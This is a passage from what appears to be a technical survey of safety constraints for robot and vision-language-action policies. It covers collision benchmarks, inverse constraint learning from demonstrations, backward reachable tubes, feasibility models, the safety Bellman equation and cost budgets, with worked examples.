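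A simulator setting determines whether an agent that walks into a wall glides along it (*sliding*, the usual choice) or stays where it is (*blocking*). Pham and colleagues ran the same unmodified agents under both settings, on the same 1,839 episodes in buildings absent from their training. This in effect tests the agents under changed dynamics, since the same command at a wall has a different result under each setting.

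| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

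Under sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful episodes included contact, and OmniNav, the most successful agent, had the highest share. The first collision typically came a third to almost half of the way through, so the contact was not limited to bumps at the goal. On a second set of episodes with longer routes, the two agents tested had contact in more than 78% of their successes.

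The agents had been relying on the simulator to carry them past obstacles, and their success rate fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points after the switch to blocking. The switch would have had little effect on an agent that had learned to keep clear of walls, because it would rarely have touched one. Of the episodes that had succeeded with contact, 44% to 91% failed under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had succeeded without contact.

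They also failed to adjust when a command stopped working. Between 82.3% and 99.3% of the blocked steps repeated a forward move that had already failed from the same spot and heading. CMA, a model from 2020, averaged about 300 blocked steps per episode, in episodes limited to 500 actions. A policy trained only on uninterrupted motion would behave like this. But if its training never discouraged contact, it had no constraint to generalize, and the test reveals a gap in the training signal.

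Pham and colleagues next tested whether, under blocking, an agent's own outputs could predict a collision within the next three actions. They measured accuracy as the probability that a signal ranks a decision followed by a collision above one that is not, so guessing scores 0.5.

The signals from the policy were its uncertainty over the available choices, the gap between its top two choices, and the probability it gave to stopping. These scored between 0.301 and 0.673. A score well below 0.5 is still informative, because the signal could be reversed, but the direction differed between agents. Clearance computed from depth images scored 0.759 to 0.832, and a record of earlier failed moves scored 0.862 to 0.981. That record is useless for the first collision at a new spot. For those first collisions, depth still scored 0.714 to 0.851, while the policy signals scored 0.478 to 0.645.

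Choosing the policy's second-best option would seldom have helped either, because only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative with nearly as high a score. Pham and colleagues tested only these scores, not the networks' hidden states, so the agents may have represented the danger internally without it affecting the scores.

The study added a simple guard to show that the missing information was usable. The guard vetoes a forward step if the depth images show less than 5 cm of clearance or if the same step has failed before, turns the agent towards a clear direction and then returns control to the policy. On five agents under blocking, it removed 62% to 98% of the collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Under sliding, success stayed about the same, but more of the successes were collision-free. The guard needs depth images from all around the agent, which a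 policy may not receive, so the comparison does not prove that each policy ignored information it had.

VLN-SAFE measures contact but not harm. Its simulator doesn't model impact forces or moving people, so brushing a curtain rail counts the same as walking into a glass door. Still, the benchmark reveals behaviour that success rates miss. Robot arms have a similar problem. *OmniGuide* (2026) notes that policies for kitchen tasks can frequently collide with the furniture and still have high success rates.

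Blocking changes the dynamics more crudely than worn brakes or a heavier load would. *LIBERO-Safety* can vary surface friction between scenes, but this has little effect on how quickly an arm stops in mid-air. Neither *LIBERO-Safety* nor *ForesightSafety-VLA* tests whether a policy keeps a greater distance when its robot needs longer to stop. That test would most clearly distinguish a constraint based on dynamics from a habit of staying a fixed distance away.

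### A higher reward for violating

The reward test is difficult to apply to most current robot models. A policy trained by imitation, such as π0.5, has no reward input that an experimenter could raise. With reinforcement learning, the experimenter can raise the reward and continue training, but the added training changes the policy. The outcome then depends on both what the policy had already learned and whether the training method protects the constraint.

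An experiment in *SafeDojo* suggests that this protection can be fragile. The method raises the weight on predicted collisions whenever they exceed a set budget and lowers it otherwise, so in principle it should find a suitable weight. But on the one task tested, safe success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. *SafeDojo* attributes this to training for only 20 to 100 updates, too few to erase the effect of the starting weight. A method this sensitive to its starting weight could well be sensitive to a change in reward too, although the experiment did not vary the reward.

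For a VLA, an instruction can take the place of the reward, because a request for something dangerous makes the violation part of the task. A policy with a learned constraint should refuse or find a safe way to comply. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, safe success dropped and safety costs rose sharply at the two hardest levels of instruction. But those levels combine dangerous requests with ambiguous wording and deliberate attacks, so the policies may have misunderstood some instructions rather than broken a safety limit to follow them.

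## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

*Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer from safe demonstrations which behaviour the expert ruled out. Suppose a person wants to steer a delivery robot from a loading bay to a lift by the shortest route. The straight line is 10 m long, yet the person takes the robot on a 14 m route around a patch of floor that looks empty. Something on the straight line was probably forbidden, and a learning algorithm can infer this without any robot driving onto the patch.

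This conclusion assumes that the person was trying to minimize distance and was skilled enough to find the shorter route, and that the robot could have driven straight. If the person took the detour to collect a parcel, or because the robot's wheels could not climb a step in the floor, the inferred rule may not exist.

### A map of safe and forbidden cells

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this inference into an algorithm. The algorithm takes the demonstrations, the cost to be minimized in each task (a reward with the sign reversed), the robot's dynamics and the limits on its commands.

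1. For each demonstration, the algorithm generates trajectories with the same start and goal that the robot could execute and that cost less. It starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is still cheaper and executable, and repeats.
2. It divides the space in which the constraint may lie, such as the floor, into cells. Each cell will get a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe.
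3. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be 0. Every cheaper trajectory must cross at least one cell marked 1, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.
4. A solver searches for a map that meets all these conditions. To find the cells that are certainly unsafe, it sets one cell at a time to 0 and looks for a consistent map. If none exists, that cell must be unsafe.

If a trajectory scores better than the demonstration on the task objective but crosses 20 unvisited cells, it shows only that at least one of those cells is unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short stretches of a demonstration, ideally a single point, to narrow the unsafe cell down to fewer candidates.

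A 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region illustrates the gain. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ maps are possible, about 34 million. Four demonstrations cross all but eight cells, so an algorithm that uses only the crossed cells is left with 2⁸ = 256 maps. If it also uses the more efficient routes that the expert declined, it can prove that six of the eight cells are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is, which leaves three maps. More demonstrations cannot narrow these down, because no task has a more efficient route that crosses only one of those two cells.

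If the robot moves at most Δx per time step, the algorithm can prove a state unsafe only if that state lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. Any path that goes deeper crosses the edge first, so the edge alone can explain why the expert avoided that path. A robot that stays outside the region only needs to know where the edge is. The objective the expert minimizes can also hide parts of the edge. When the objective is path length, a straight-line demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it reveals nothing about the hazards beside it.

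### Making the demonstrations likely

A grid becomes unmanageable for a robot with a dozen joints. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable, and later methods represent the constraint with a neural network. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, write out the neural version. A network φ estimates, for each state and action, the probability that the step is permitted. Multiplying φ over all the steps of a trajectory τ gives I(τ), the degree to which the whole trajectory is permitted. The expert is assumed to favor rewarding trajectories exponentially:

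p(τ) = I(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / Z,

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of I(τ) · exp(r(τ)) over all trajectories.

Training adjusts φ to make the demonstrations more probable, either by raising φ on the demonstrated steps or by lowering it elsewhere, which shrinks Z. Suppose the only routes are a shortcut with a reward of 3, the demonstrated route with 1 and a slow route with 0. With no constraint, the demonstrated route has a probability of 11%. Forbidding the shortcut raises this to 73%, while forbidding only the slow route raises it to 12%. The method therefore most strongly forbids the most rewarding behaviour that the expert did not choose, as the core inference requires.

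However, forbidding both alternatives would raise the probability to 100%, even though nothing suggests that the slow route is dangerous. Such methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

Summing over all of a real robot's possible trajectories is infeasible, so the usual algorithms train a policy under the current estimate of the constraint, compare its behaviour with the expert's, update the estimate and repeat. This takes a great deal of computation. The policy can also violate the true constraint while the estimate is still wrong, so training on a real robot risks the unsafe behaviour that the constraint is meant to prevent.

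Papadopoulos and Vouros criticize the product I(τ) as both too strict and too lenient. If every step of a 200-step trajectory has a φ of 0.99, the trajectory scores only 0.13. But a step with a φ of 0.5, where the network's output is most uncertain, only halves a trajectory's weight, while one extra point of reward multiplies it by 2.7, so a policy may take the uncertain step to gain the point. Their own algorithm discourages the policy from assigning higher value to undemonstrated steps than to similar demonstrated ones, instead of trying to recover a constraint.

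The limits described so far apply at every step. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) extends the approach to limits that the expert meets only on average across episodes. Such a limit can describe a budget for wear or energy, but it would poorly model a rule against hitting people.

### Optimality conditions

The shape of a demonstration is also evidence about the constraint, even without other trajectories for comparison. If an expert has found the best permitted behaviour, something must block every small change that would increase the reward. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this as a set of equations. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, look for the constraint that leaves the smallest error in these equations.

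Take a cart on an empty track whose reward equals its speed v. Its motor can reach 2 m/s, but the expert drives at a steady 1 m/s. Suppose the constraint has the form v ≤ θ, with θ unknown. The equations use the *Lagrangian*

L = −v + λ(v − θ),

in which the multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint pushes back against the reward. At the best permitted speed, v ≤ θ, λ ≥ 0, λ(v − θ) = 0, and the derivative of L with respect to v is zero. The derivative is −1 + λ, so λ = 1. Since λ is not zero, v − θ must be, and θ = 1 m/s. One demonstration is enough to determine the limit.

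For a robot that acts over many steps, the Lagrangian adds up the rewards and constraints of all the steps and includes the dynamics:

L = −Σ r(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ νₜ · (xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)) + Σ λₜ c(xₜ, uₜ).

Here x is the state, u the action, f the dynamics and c the unknown constraint, which is positive when the robot violates it. The multipliers ν apply to the dynamics.

Methods of this kind usually need exact equations for the dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replaced these equations with a neural network trained on a single expert trajectory. For each of four simulated robots, they assumed the form of the constraint was known and estimated one unknown number in it. For a quadcopter, they recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly, at 64. For a running robot called HalfCheetah,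 they estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98. The estimate for a four-legged "ant" with the same limit was less accurate, at −2.05, probably because its demonstrations fit the optimality conditions less well.

### Counterfactual KKT

When the form of the constraint is also unknown, the KKT conditions provide little information about it away from the demonstrations. ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from fixed recordings, supplements the demonstrations with data from policies that may have violated the constraint. Zhang and colleagues propose Counterfactual KKT, which uses a learned model to generate behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

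1. A network learns the dynamics from the expert's recorded steps.
2. The method cuts stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations and adds random noise to the actions, producing 64 variations of each stretch.
3. The network predicts where each variation would lead. It also predicts the result of the expert's own actions, so that both sides of the comparison come from the same model.
4. The method scores each stretch by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its last state. It keeps the variations that beat the expert and treats them as probable violations.

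The paper proves that this selection is correct if the expert, the model and the estimate of future reward are all perfect. If a variation outperformed the expert without violating a constraint, joining it to the best permitted continuation would give a permitted trajectory better than the expert's. This would contradict the assumption that the expert is perfect.

A second network, ĉ, learns the constraint by minimizing a weighted sum of two losses. The first is an average over the expert's steps:

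‖∇Lₜ‖² + w₁ · max(ĉ, 0)² + w₂ · (λĉ)² + w₃ · |ĉ|.

Its first term is the error in the KKT equations for a single step. The second penalizes the network for classifying an expert step as a violation, and the third enforces the condition that λĉ is zero. The last keeps ĉ close to zero on the expert's steps, so that the network cannot simply rate them all as far inside the safe region. The second loss is an average over the variations that beat the expert:

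max(m − c̄, 0)²,

where c̄ is the mean of ĉ along the variation and m is a positive margin. It pushes the network to rate these variations as violations. Using one step at a time is a compromise, because the equations for whole trajectories caused numerical breakdowns on two tasks and poor rewards on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each learned forbidden region by dividing its overlap with the true region by the total area the two cover. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. To compare methods with different scales, they marked the worst-rated 15% of each map as forbidden, so the scores reflect the shape of the learned region more than the method's own choice of threshold. A planner using Counterfactual KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% using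 ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because the controller cut across corners.

The next experiments used five simulated walking and running tasks. The table gives the average number of steps that violated a constraint in each 1,000-step episode.

| Robot | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
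| Ant | Combined speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot joint within 0.3 of centre | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position no lower than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 35% to 97%, but the walker still broke its speed limit on 7% of steps, and results varied widely between training runs. The phrase "without unsafe data" in the title applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues used the learned constraint to filter 200,000 additional recorded steps from imperfect policies, and many of those steps were violations.

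The generated variations mostly matched the theory's prediction. On every task, at least 92% of those the method kept contained a state that violates the true constraint. On HalfCheetah, none violated it at the first step, but 83% did at the last. A different action takes time to affect the robot's position, so a method that looked only one step ahead would have learned nothing on this task.

When trained with both losses, the network permitted a share of steps that differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the generated variations alone and 23 for the KKT loss alone. With only the generated variations, the network ranked states fairly well by danger but classified every step in the additional recordings as forbidden. HalfCheetah then had no violations because it hardly moved. With only the KKT loss, the network permitted too much on four of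 the five tasks, and on those four it ranked states about as well as chance.

### Why the learned constraint is a backward reachable tube

These methods try to infer the constraint that the expert had in mind, such as "don't hit the trees". Qadri and colleagues proved that demonstrations are generally not enough to identify it. At best, the methods can recover the backward reachable tube, which contains the states the constraint forbids and also the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

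Their proof starts from a lemma about two experts with the same reward, one who must stay out of the failure set and one who must stay out of the whole tube. The lemma states that the same policies are best for both. A policy that entered the tube would later end up in the failure set, so the first expert must avoid the tube as well. The second expert automatically avoids the failure set because it is part of the tube. Therefore, no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule an expert was following.

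For the cart that can brake at 2 m/s², the experts never exceed 2.0 m/s when they are 1.0 m from the shelf. The learned constraint therefore forbids 2.2 m/s at that distance, even though the cart has not touched anything.

The theorem then shows that an idealized learner recovers exactly the tube. The learner begins with no constraint and trains a policy that maximizes reward plus *entropy*, a bonus for varying its actions. Because of the bonus, the policy visits every state at least occasionally, including the trees. A classifier then compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state s. The best possible classifier gives the score

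ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is the frequency of visits. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside it the score is finite, and the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The last step needs *full support*, meaning that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. The theorem guarantees this by giving the expert the same entropy bonus. A human driver does not visit every harmless part of a forest, and the harmless parts that nobody visits get the same infinite score as a tree. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full support is hard to guarantee in practice. Pooling demonstrations of many tasks helps because different destinations take the expert to different places.

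The proof also treats every entry into the tube as fatal, although the tube is defined for the worst disturbance the model allows. An expert driving on a calm day could safely cross a state that is fatal only in a strong gust, and the demonstrations would then show that state as safe.

To test the theorem under less ideal conditions, Qadri and colleagues simulated a *Dubins car*, a vehicle that moves in the direction it faces. The car had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. They trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then applied the algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). The algorithm alternates between training a policy for each task under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that penalizes those policies as much as possible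 relative to the experts.

The experiment compared two versions of the car, both with a base forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and the other by up to 0.7, and the same limits applied to their turning rates. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could back away at 0.9, faster than a head-on push of 0.6. The other could back away at only 0.1, so it had to turn in time.

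For each car, Qadri and colleagues computed the true tube on a grid of 8 million states. The less agile car had a visibly larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was larger too. Both learned constraints resembled the true tubes, with errors that they attribute to places the experts rarely visited. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that this is why the difference between tube and obstacle had gone unnoticed, since earlier research often used agile systems.

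### Transferring a constraint to another robot

Because the tube depends on the dynamics, a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. A constraint learned from a less agile robot makes a more agile one overconservative. Suppose an expert demonstrates with a cart that can brake at only 1 m/s², and so never exceeds 1.41 m/s at 1.0 m from the shelf. A cart that can brake at 2 m/s² could safely travel at 2.0 m/s at that distance, but the learned constraint would limit it to 1.41 m/s.

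The paper also covers the opposite case, in which the source robot is so agile that its tube equals the failure set. A less agile robot can train with this constraint without losing performance because, by the lemma, avoiding the failure set under its own dynamics is equivalent to avoiding its own tube.

Qadri and colleagues also list the transfer from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one as overconservative. They reason that the clumsy robot will treat the other robot's tube as a failure set and add its own margin around it. But their setup assumes that the clumsy robot's tube contains the moderate one's, so a clumsy robot that stays outside its own tube is already outside the smaller one and needs no extra margin. For example, a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² has to stay below 1.41 m/s at the 1.0 m mark anyway, so a learned limit of 2.0 m/s does not restrict it further. The problem they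 describe can occur when neither tube contains the other, such as when one robot brakes better and the other turns better.

Transferring a constraint to a less agile robot is riskier if the constraint is used only to check the next state. At 1.9 m/s, the cart with the weaker brakes would satisfy a 2.0 m/s limit even though it could no longer stop in time. Training can correct for this because the policy encounters the resulting violations.

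As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint for each of several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This intersection should approximate the failure set. For carts that brake at 1, 2 and 4 m/s², the speed limits at 1.0 m are 1.41, 2.0 and 2.83 m/s. The intersection forbids only speeds above 2.83 m/s, so it is the tube of the cart with the best brakes. It would approach the failure set only if one of the carts could stop almost instantly, or if the robots had different strengths. A hazard missing from any one of the learned constraints would also be missing from the intersection, so omissions would accumulate and make it permit more unsafe states.

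### When a constraint looks like a reward

So far, the learner has known the expert's reward. If it doesn't, a detour around a patch of floor could mean that the patch is forbidden or that the expert mildly dislikes it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a constraint and a preference can produce identical behaviour.

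In their example, an expert repeatedly chooses between action A, with a reward of 0, and action B, with a reward of 2. With an entropy bonus and no constraint, the expert would choose B 88% of the time. A constraint limits B to 75%, and the expert chooses it exactly that often. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint can explain this behavior perfectly with a reward of about 1.10 for B and no constraint. Subtracting a penalty of about 0.90 from B's true reward therefore has the same effect as the limit. The paper proves that an equivalent penalty exists for any constrained problem where some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare and a bonus, such as entropy, makes the best policy unique.

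The two explanations imply different behavior once the reward changes. If B becomes worth 4, an expert with a constraint will still choose it 75% of the time, while an expert with a fixed penalty of 0.90 will choose it 96% of the time. A learner that has seen only the original task has no basis for predicting which will happen.

Even an observer who knows the constraint cannot fully recover the reward. The expert would choose B 75% of the time for any reward of 1.10 or more, because the limit prevents a higher share. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward carries over to all slightly different dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations generally don't determine the reward that precisely, but they can if the designer restricts the possible rewards in advance to a family that cannot have the same effect as the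 constraint.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) uses this ambiguity to simplify training. Standard methods learn a constraint function c and a multiplier λ, and train the policy on the reward r − λc. If the family of possible functions contains every positive multiple of each of its members, it also contains λc. A method can then learn λc directly as a penalty, with one fewer nested optimization. Hugessen and colleagues report that this simpler method performs as well as or better than earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks.

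Their result means that the distinction has no practical effect when a robot performs the expert's task with the expert's reward. But the learned penalty has the right size only for that reward, and a larger reward can outweigh it. The learner needs demonstrations with different rewards to establish that a boundary is a constraint. If the expert goes around the patch both on a leisurely delivery and in an emergency, a mild dislike of the patch is unlikely to explain the detour. Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each task's cost function is known.

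### Unknown rewards and imperfect experts

The assumption that the true reward is known is hard to drop. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in Counterfactual KKT with one that a network had learned, the robots committed about two to six times as many violations. The KKT equations use the reward's derivatives with respect to state and action, and a network can predict the reward accurately while getting its derivatives wrong. Training the network to match the derivatives as well reduced violations on all five tasks, and returned them to roughly their original level on two. However, this training used the true reward's derivatives, which aren't available when the reward is unknown.

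Experts also make mistakes, and a shortcut that an expert misses looks forbidden. If a demonstration is known to cost at most 10% more than the best one, the algorithm can consider only alternatives whose cost is lower by more than that margin, but then it may learn very little. For demonstrations by people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues instead assigned each alternative route a probability of being unsafe. They treated any route costing less than 90% of the demonstrated one as certainly unsafe and lowered the probability steadily to zero at equal cost, so a route at 95% of the cost had a 50% probability of being unsafe. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

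Demonstrations from even a perfect expert don't reveal every hazard. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) explain that an alternative with less reward than the expert's behaviour provides no evidence of a constraint, since the expert had no reason to choose it. Suppose a corridor is a long way round and has an open stairwell. A method that looks for the smallest set of constraints will permit the corridor, so the robot will drive towards the stairs when the next delivery makes that the shortest route. A classifier like the one in the theorem by Qadri and colleagues has the opposite bias and forbids the corridor because no expert went there, whether or not it has a stairwell.

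### When a physical limit looks like a safety rule

A learner can also infer false constraints from the expert's physical limits. The earlier cart drove at 1 m/s with a motor capable of 2 m/s, and the KKT conditions correctly gave a speed limit of 1 m/s. Now suppose there is no speed limit, but the motor's top speed is 1 m/s. If the learner still believes the motor can reach 2 m/s, it solves the same equations and again infers θ = 1 m/s, mistaking a physical limit for a safety constraint. This is harmless on the original cart, but if an operator fits a faster motor, the cart will still be unnecessarily limited to 1 m/s.

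The algorithm by Chou and colleagues makes the same mistake if its model of the robot is wrong. Its list of trajectories that score better than the expert's on the task objective will then include some that the robot can't execute, and the solver will mark a safe cell as unsafe to explain why the expert never took them. Yue and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a learned constraint, and part of that bound grows with the error in the dynamics model.

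Counterfactual KKT is also vulnerable to this, because it learns the dynamics only from the expert's steps. On the walking robots, commands range from −1 to 1, and the random noise added to them has a standard deviation of 2. When the expert's command to a joint is zero, about 62% of the altered commands land at −1 or 1, where the model may have few examples. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot could run faster than its legs allow, the method will treat the impossible run as a violation. Zhang and colleagues list the model's accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

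An accurate model prevents these false rules, but it can't reveal a hazard beyond the robot's reach. Suppose an arm can reach 0.8 m and a glass vase stands 0.9 m away, so no demonstration goes beyond 0.8 m. A learner that isn't given the arm's length may infer a forbidden zone that starts at 0.8 m, which protects the vase by accident but also rules out 10 cm of harmless space. A learner given the arm's length will correctly infer nothing about the space beyond it. If an engineer then fits a longer arm, this learner will have no constraint protecting the vase. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the arm stopped at 0.8 m because of its length or because of a safety rule. Telling the two apart requires other data, such as what happens when the arm is commanded to move past 0.8 m.

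## Separate estimates of feasibility, safety and reward

A controller can keep infeasible, unsafe and suboptimal commands apart by learning three separate estimates:

- *Feasibility*, F(s, a), is whether the robot can execute command a in state s as given.
- *Safety*, S(s, a), is the smallest safety margin that will occur if the robot executes a and then does everything it can to stay safe. A negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable.
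- *Reward*, R(s, a), is the total reward that follows.

### The order of decisions

The controller filters a set of candidate commands in a fixed order.

1. It drops every command that the robot can't execute, because the safety and reward estimates for such a command describe a motion that won't happen.
2. It drops every remaining command with a negative S.
3. It picks the command with the highest R from those that are left.
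4. If step 2 leaves nothing, it picks the executable command with the highest S.

A command removed in step 2 stays removed however high its reward, which is how a constraint differs from a penalty. The table applies the steps in order to the cart when it is moving at 1.9 m/s, 1.0 m from the shelf, with a motor and brakes that can speed it up or slow it down at up to 2 m/s². The spare distance is the distance left to the shelf after one 0.1 s time step, minus the distance the cart then needs to stop.

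| Command | Executable | Spare distance | Earliest stop at the shelf | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 m/s² | No | | | Drop as infeasible |
| +2 m/s² | Yes | −0.30 m | | Drop as unsafe |
| 0 | Yes | −0.09 m | | Drop as unsafe |
| −1 m/s² | Yes | 0.005 m | 1.003 s | Choose |
| −2 m/s² | Yes | 0.10 m | 1.006 s | Safe but slower |

The selected command leaves only 5 mm to spare. The fastest safe action often lies at the edge of the safe ones, where a small error in S can let an unsafe action through. To allow for such errors, a designer can require S to exceed a small buffer instead of zero. With a buffer of 5 cm, the cart would brake at 2 m/s² and arrive less than 4 milliseconds later. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) includes a buffer of this kind in a method for training VLAs.

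### Generating only executable commands

A robot could learn the feasibility estimate F from its own logs. A network would predict the measured motion from the state and the command, and a command would count as infeasible if the predicted motion fell too far short of the commanded motion.

Published feasibility models usually cover more than this. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, define one as

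G(s, a) = max over s′ of [C(s, a, s′) + min over π of C^π(s′)],

where C measures how far the next transition breaks the limits, and C^π(s′) is the worst violation that can follow from s′ under policy π. An action is allowed if G is zero. For a simulated arm with seven joints, they wrote a model by hand that looks one step ahead and checks joint limits, joint speeds and collisions with obstacles. It therefore mixes F with part of S. If C counted only the hardware's limits, the same definition would describe what the robot can do.

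A controller can use such a model in several ways. It can replace a forbidden command with a fixed fallback, such as standing still. It can draw new commands until it finds an allowed one, or it can move the command to the nearest allowed one, which is called projection. On the simulated arm, the fallback almost prevented learning at first, presumably because it replaced most early commands. Drawing new commands made training unstable. Projection worked well but took much more computing time.

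Theile and colleagues instead train a generator that turns any input into an allowed action. For the cart, the formula a = 2·tanh(z) is enough, since it gives a command between −2 and +2 m/s² for any number z the policy outputs. If worn brakes limit deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the formula becomes a = 0.25 + 1.75·tanh(z). An arm among obstacles has a much more irregular set of allowed actions, sometimes in separate pieces, such as passing on the left or on the right. A network therefore learns the mapping and is trained to spread its outputs evenly over everything the feasibility model allows. The policy then learns which z brings the most reward. On the arm, the generator combined with the standing-still fallback got the most reward of any method and caused no violations. The generator also beat projection in a flight-planning task where the vehicle could not stop and the feasibility model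 was only approximate. Each result comes from three training runs.

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator without any examples of allowed actions. Theirs is a normalizing flow, a network that maps each input to exactly one output and back again. It minimizes

1000 · CV(a, s) − log |det J|,

where CV is the amount by which the generated action exceeds the limits. The determinant of J, the matrix of the flow's derivatives, measures how much the flow stretches the space of inputs. The first term pushes the outputs into the allowed region and the second makes them fill it.

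On eight simulated tasks with known limits on the actions, the flow's outputs broke the limits on 0.01% to 5.04% of training steps, before a final projection corrected them. On six of the tasks, this rate was lower than for any of four earlier methods. When the limits were unknown, Brahmanage and colleagues collected data with random actions and trained a network to predict the violation one step ahead. In two tasks where a spaceship had to avoid walls, 12.06% and 10.78% of training episodes still ended in a violation, though the earlier methods did worse. One likely reason for the remaining violations is that a drifting spaceship can become unable to avoid a wall several steps before it hits it, and a one-step prediction would not detect this.

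### The safety Bellman equation

Looking further ahead requires an estimate of the worst margin still to come. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s. For the cart, this is the distance to the shelf, and it turns negative by the distance the cart overruns the shelf's edge. The best worst-case margin from a state is

V(s₀) = max over policies of min(ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), …).

The smallest number in a list is either the first number or the smallest of the rest. The current margin ℓ(s₀) is already fixed, so the policy can only affect the rest, and the best result for the rest is the value of the next state. This gives the discrete *safety Bellman equation*:

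S(s, a) = min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}, with V(s) = max over a of S(s, a).

An ordinary cost critic adds up costs over time, using C(s) = c(s) + γC(s′), whereas the safety equation takes a minimum. Control theorists study safety values of this kind in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and they call the set of states with negative V the backward reachable tube.

Suppose the cart is 0.05 m from the shelf and moving at 0.4 m/s. It can brake at once, or hold its speed for one step and then brake.

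| Choice | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 0.05 m | 0.02 m | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Hold, then brake | 0.05 m | 0.01 m | −0.02 m | −0.03 m | −0.03 m |

The equation works backwards through the second row. The cart has stopped after step 3, so the value is −0.03. After step 2 the value is min(−0.02, −0.03) = −0.03, and after step 1 it is min(0.01, −0.03) = −0.03. For holding the speed at the start, S = min(0.05, −0.03) = −0.03. The value is already negative after step 1, when the cart still has a centimetre of clearance. Adding the four margins would give +0.01, because the early clearance would outweigh the collision.

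In this form the equation is awkward to learn from. For a cart that stays where it is, V = min{ℓ, V} holds for every V up to ℓ, so an estimate that starts too low never recovers. Learning methods therefore use a discounted version,

S(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max over a′ of S(s′, a′)},

which has only one solution. With γ = 0.9, holding the speed scores −0.018 and braking at once scores 0.015. The signs are still right, but discounting has pulled the unsafe choice closer to zero, and it does so more strongly the further away the failure is.

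### Budgets for expected cost

Most constrained reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost signal at or below a limit d. The usual algorithm trains the policy on r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. It raises the multiplier λ when the average total cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. This improves on a fixed penalty because λ can rise to compensate if someone doubles the rewards.

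The budget can't distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm, though. Suppose that brushing a curtain costs 1, crushing a hand costs 50, and the budget is 0.1 per trip. A robot that brushes a curtain on one trip in 20 and a robot that crushes a hand on one trip in 1,000 both have an average cost of 0.05 per trip, which is within the budget.

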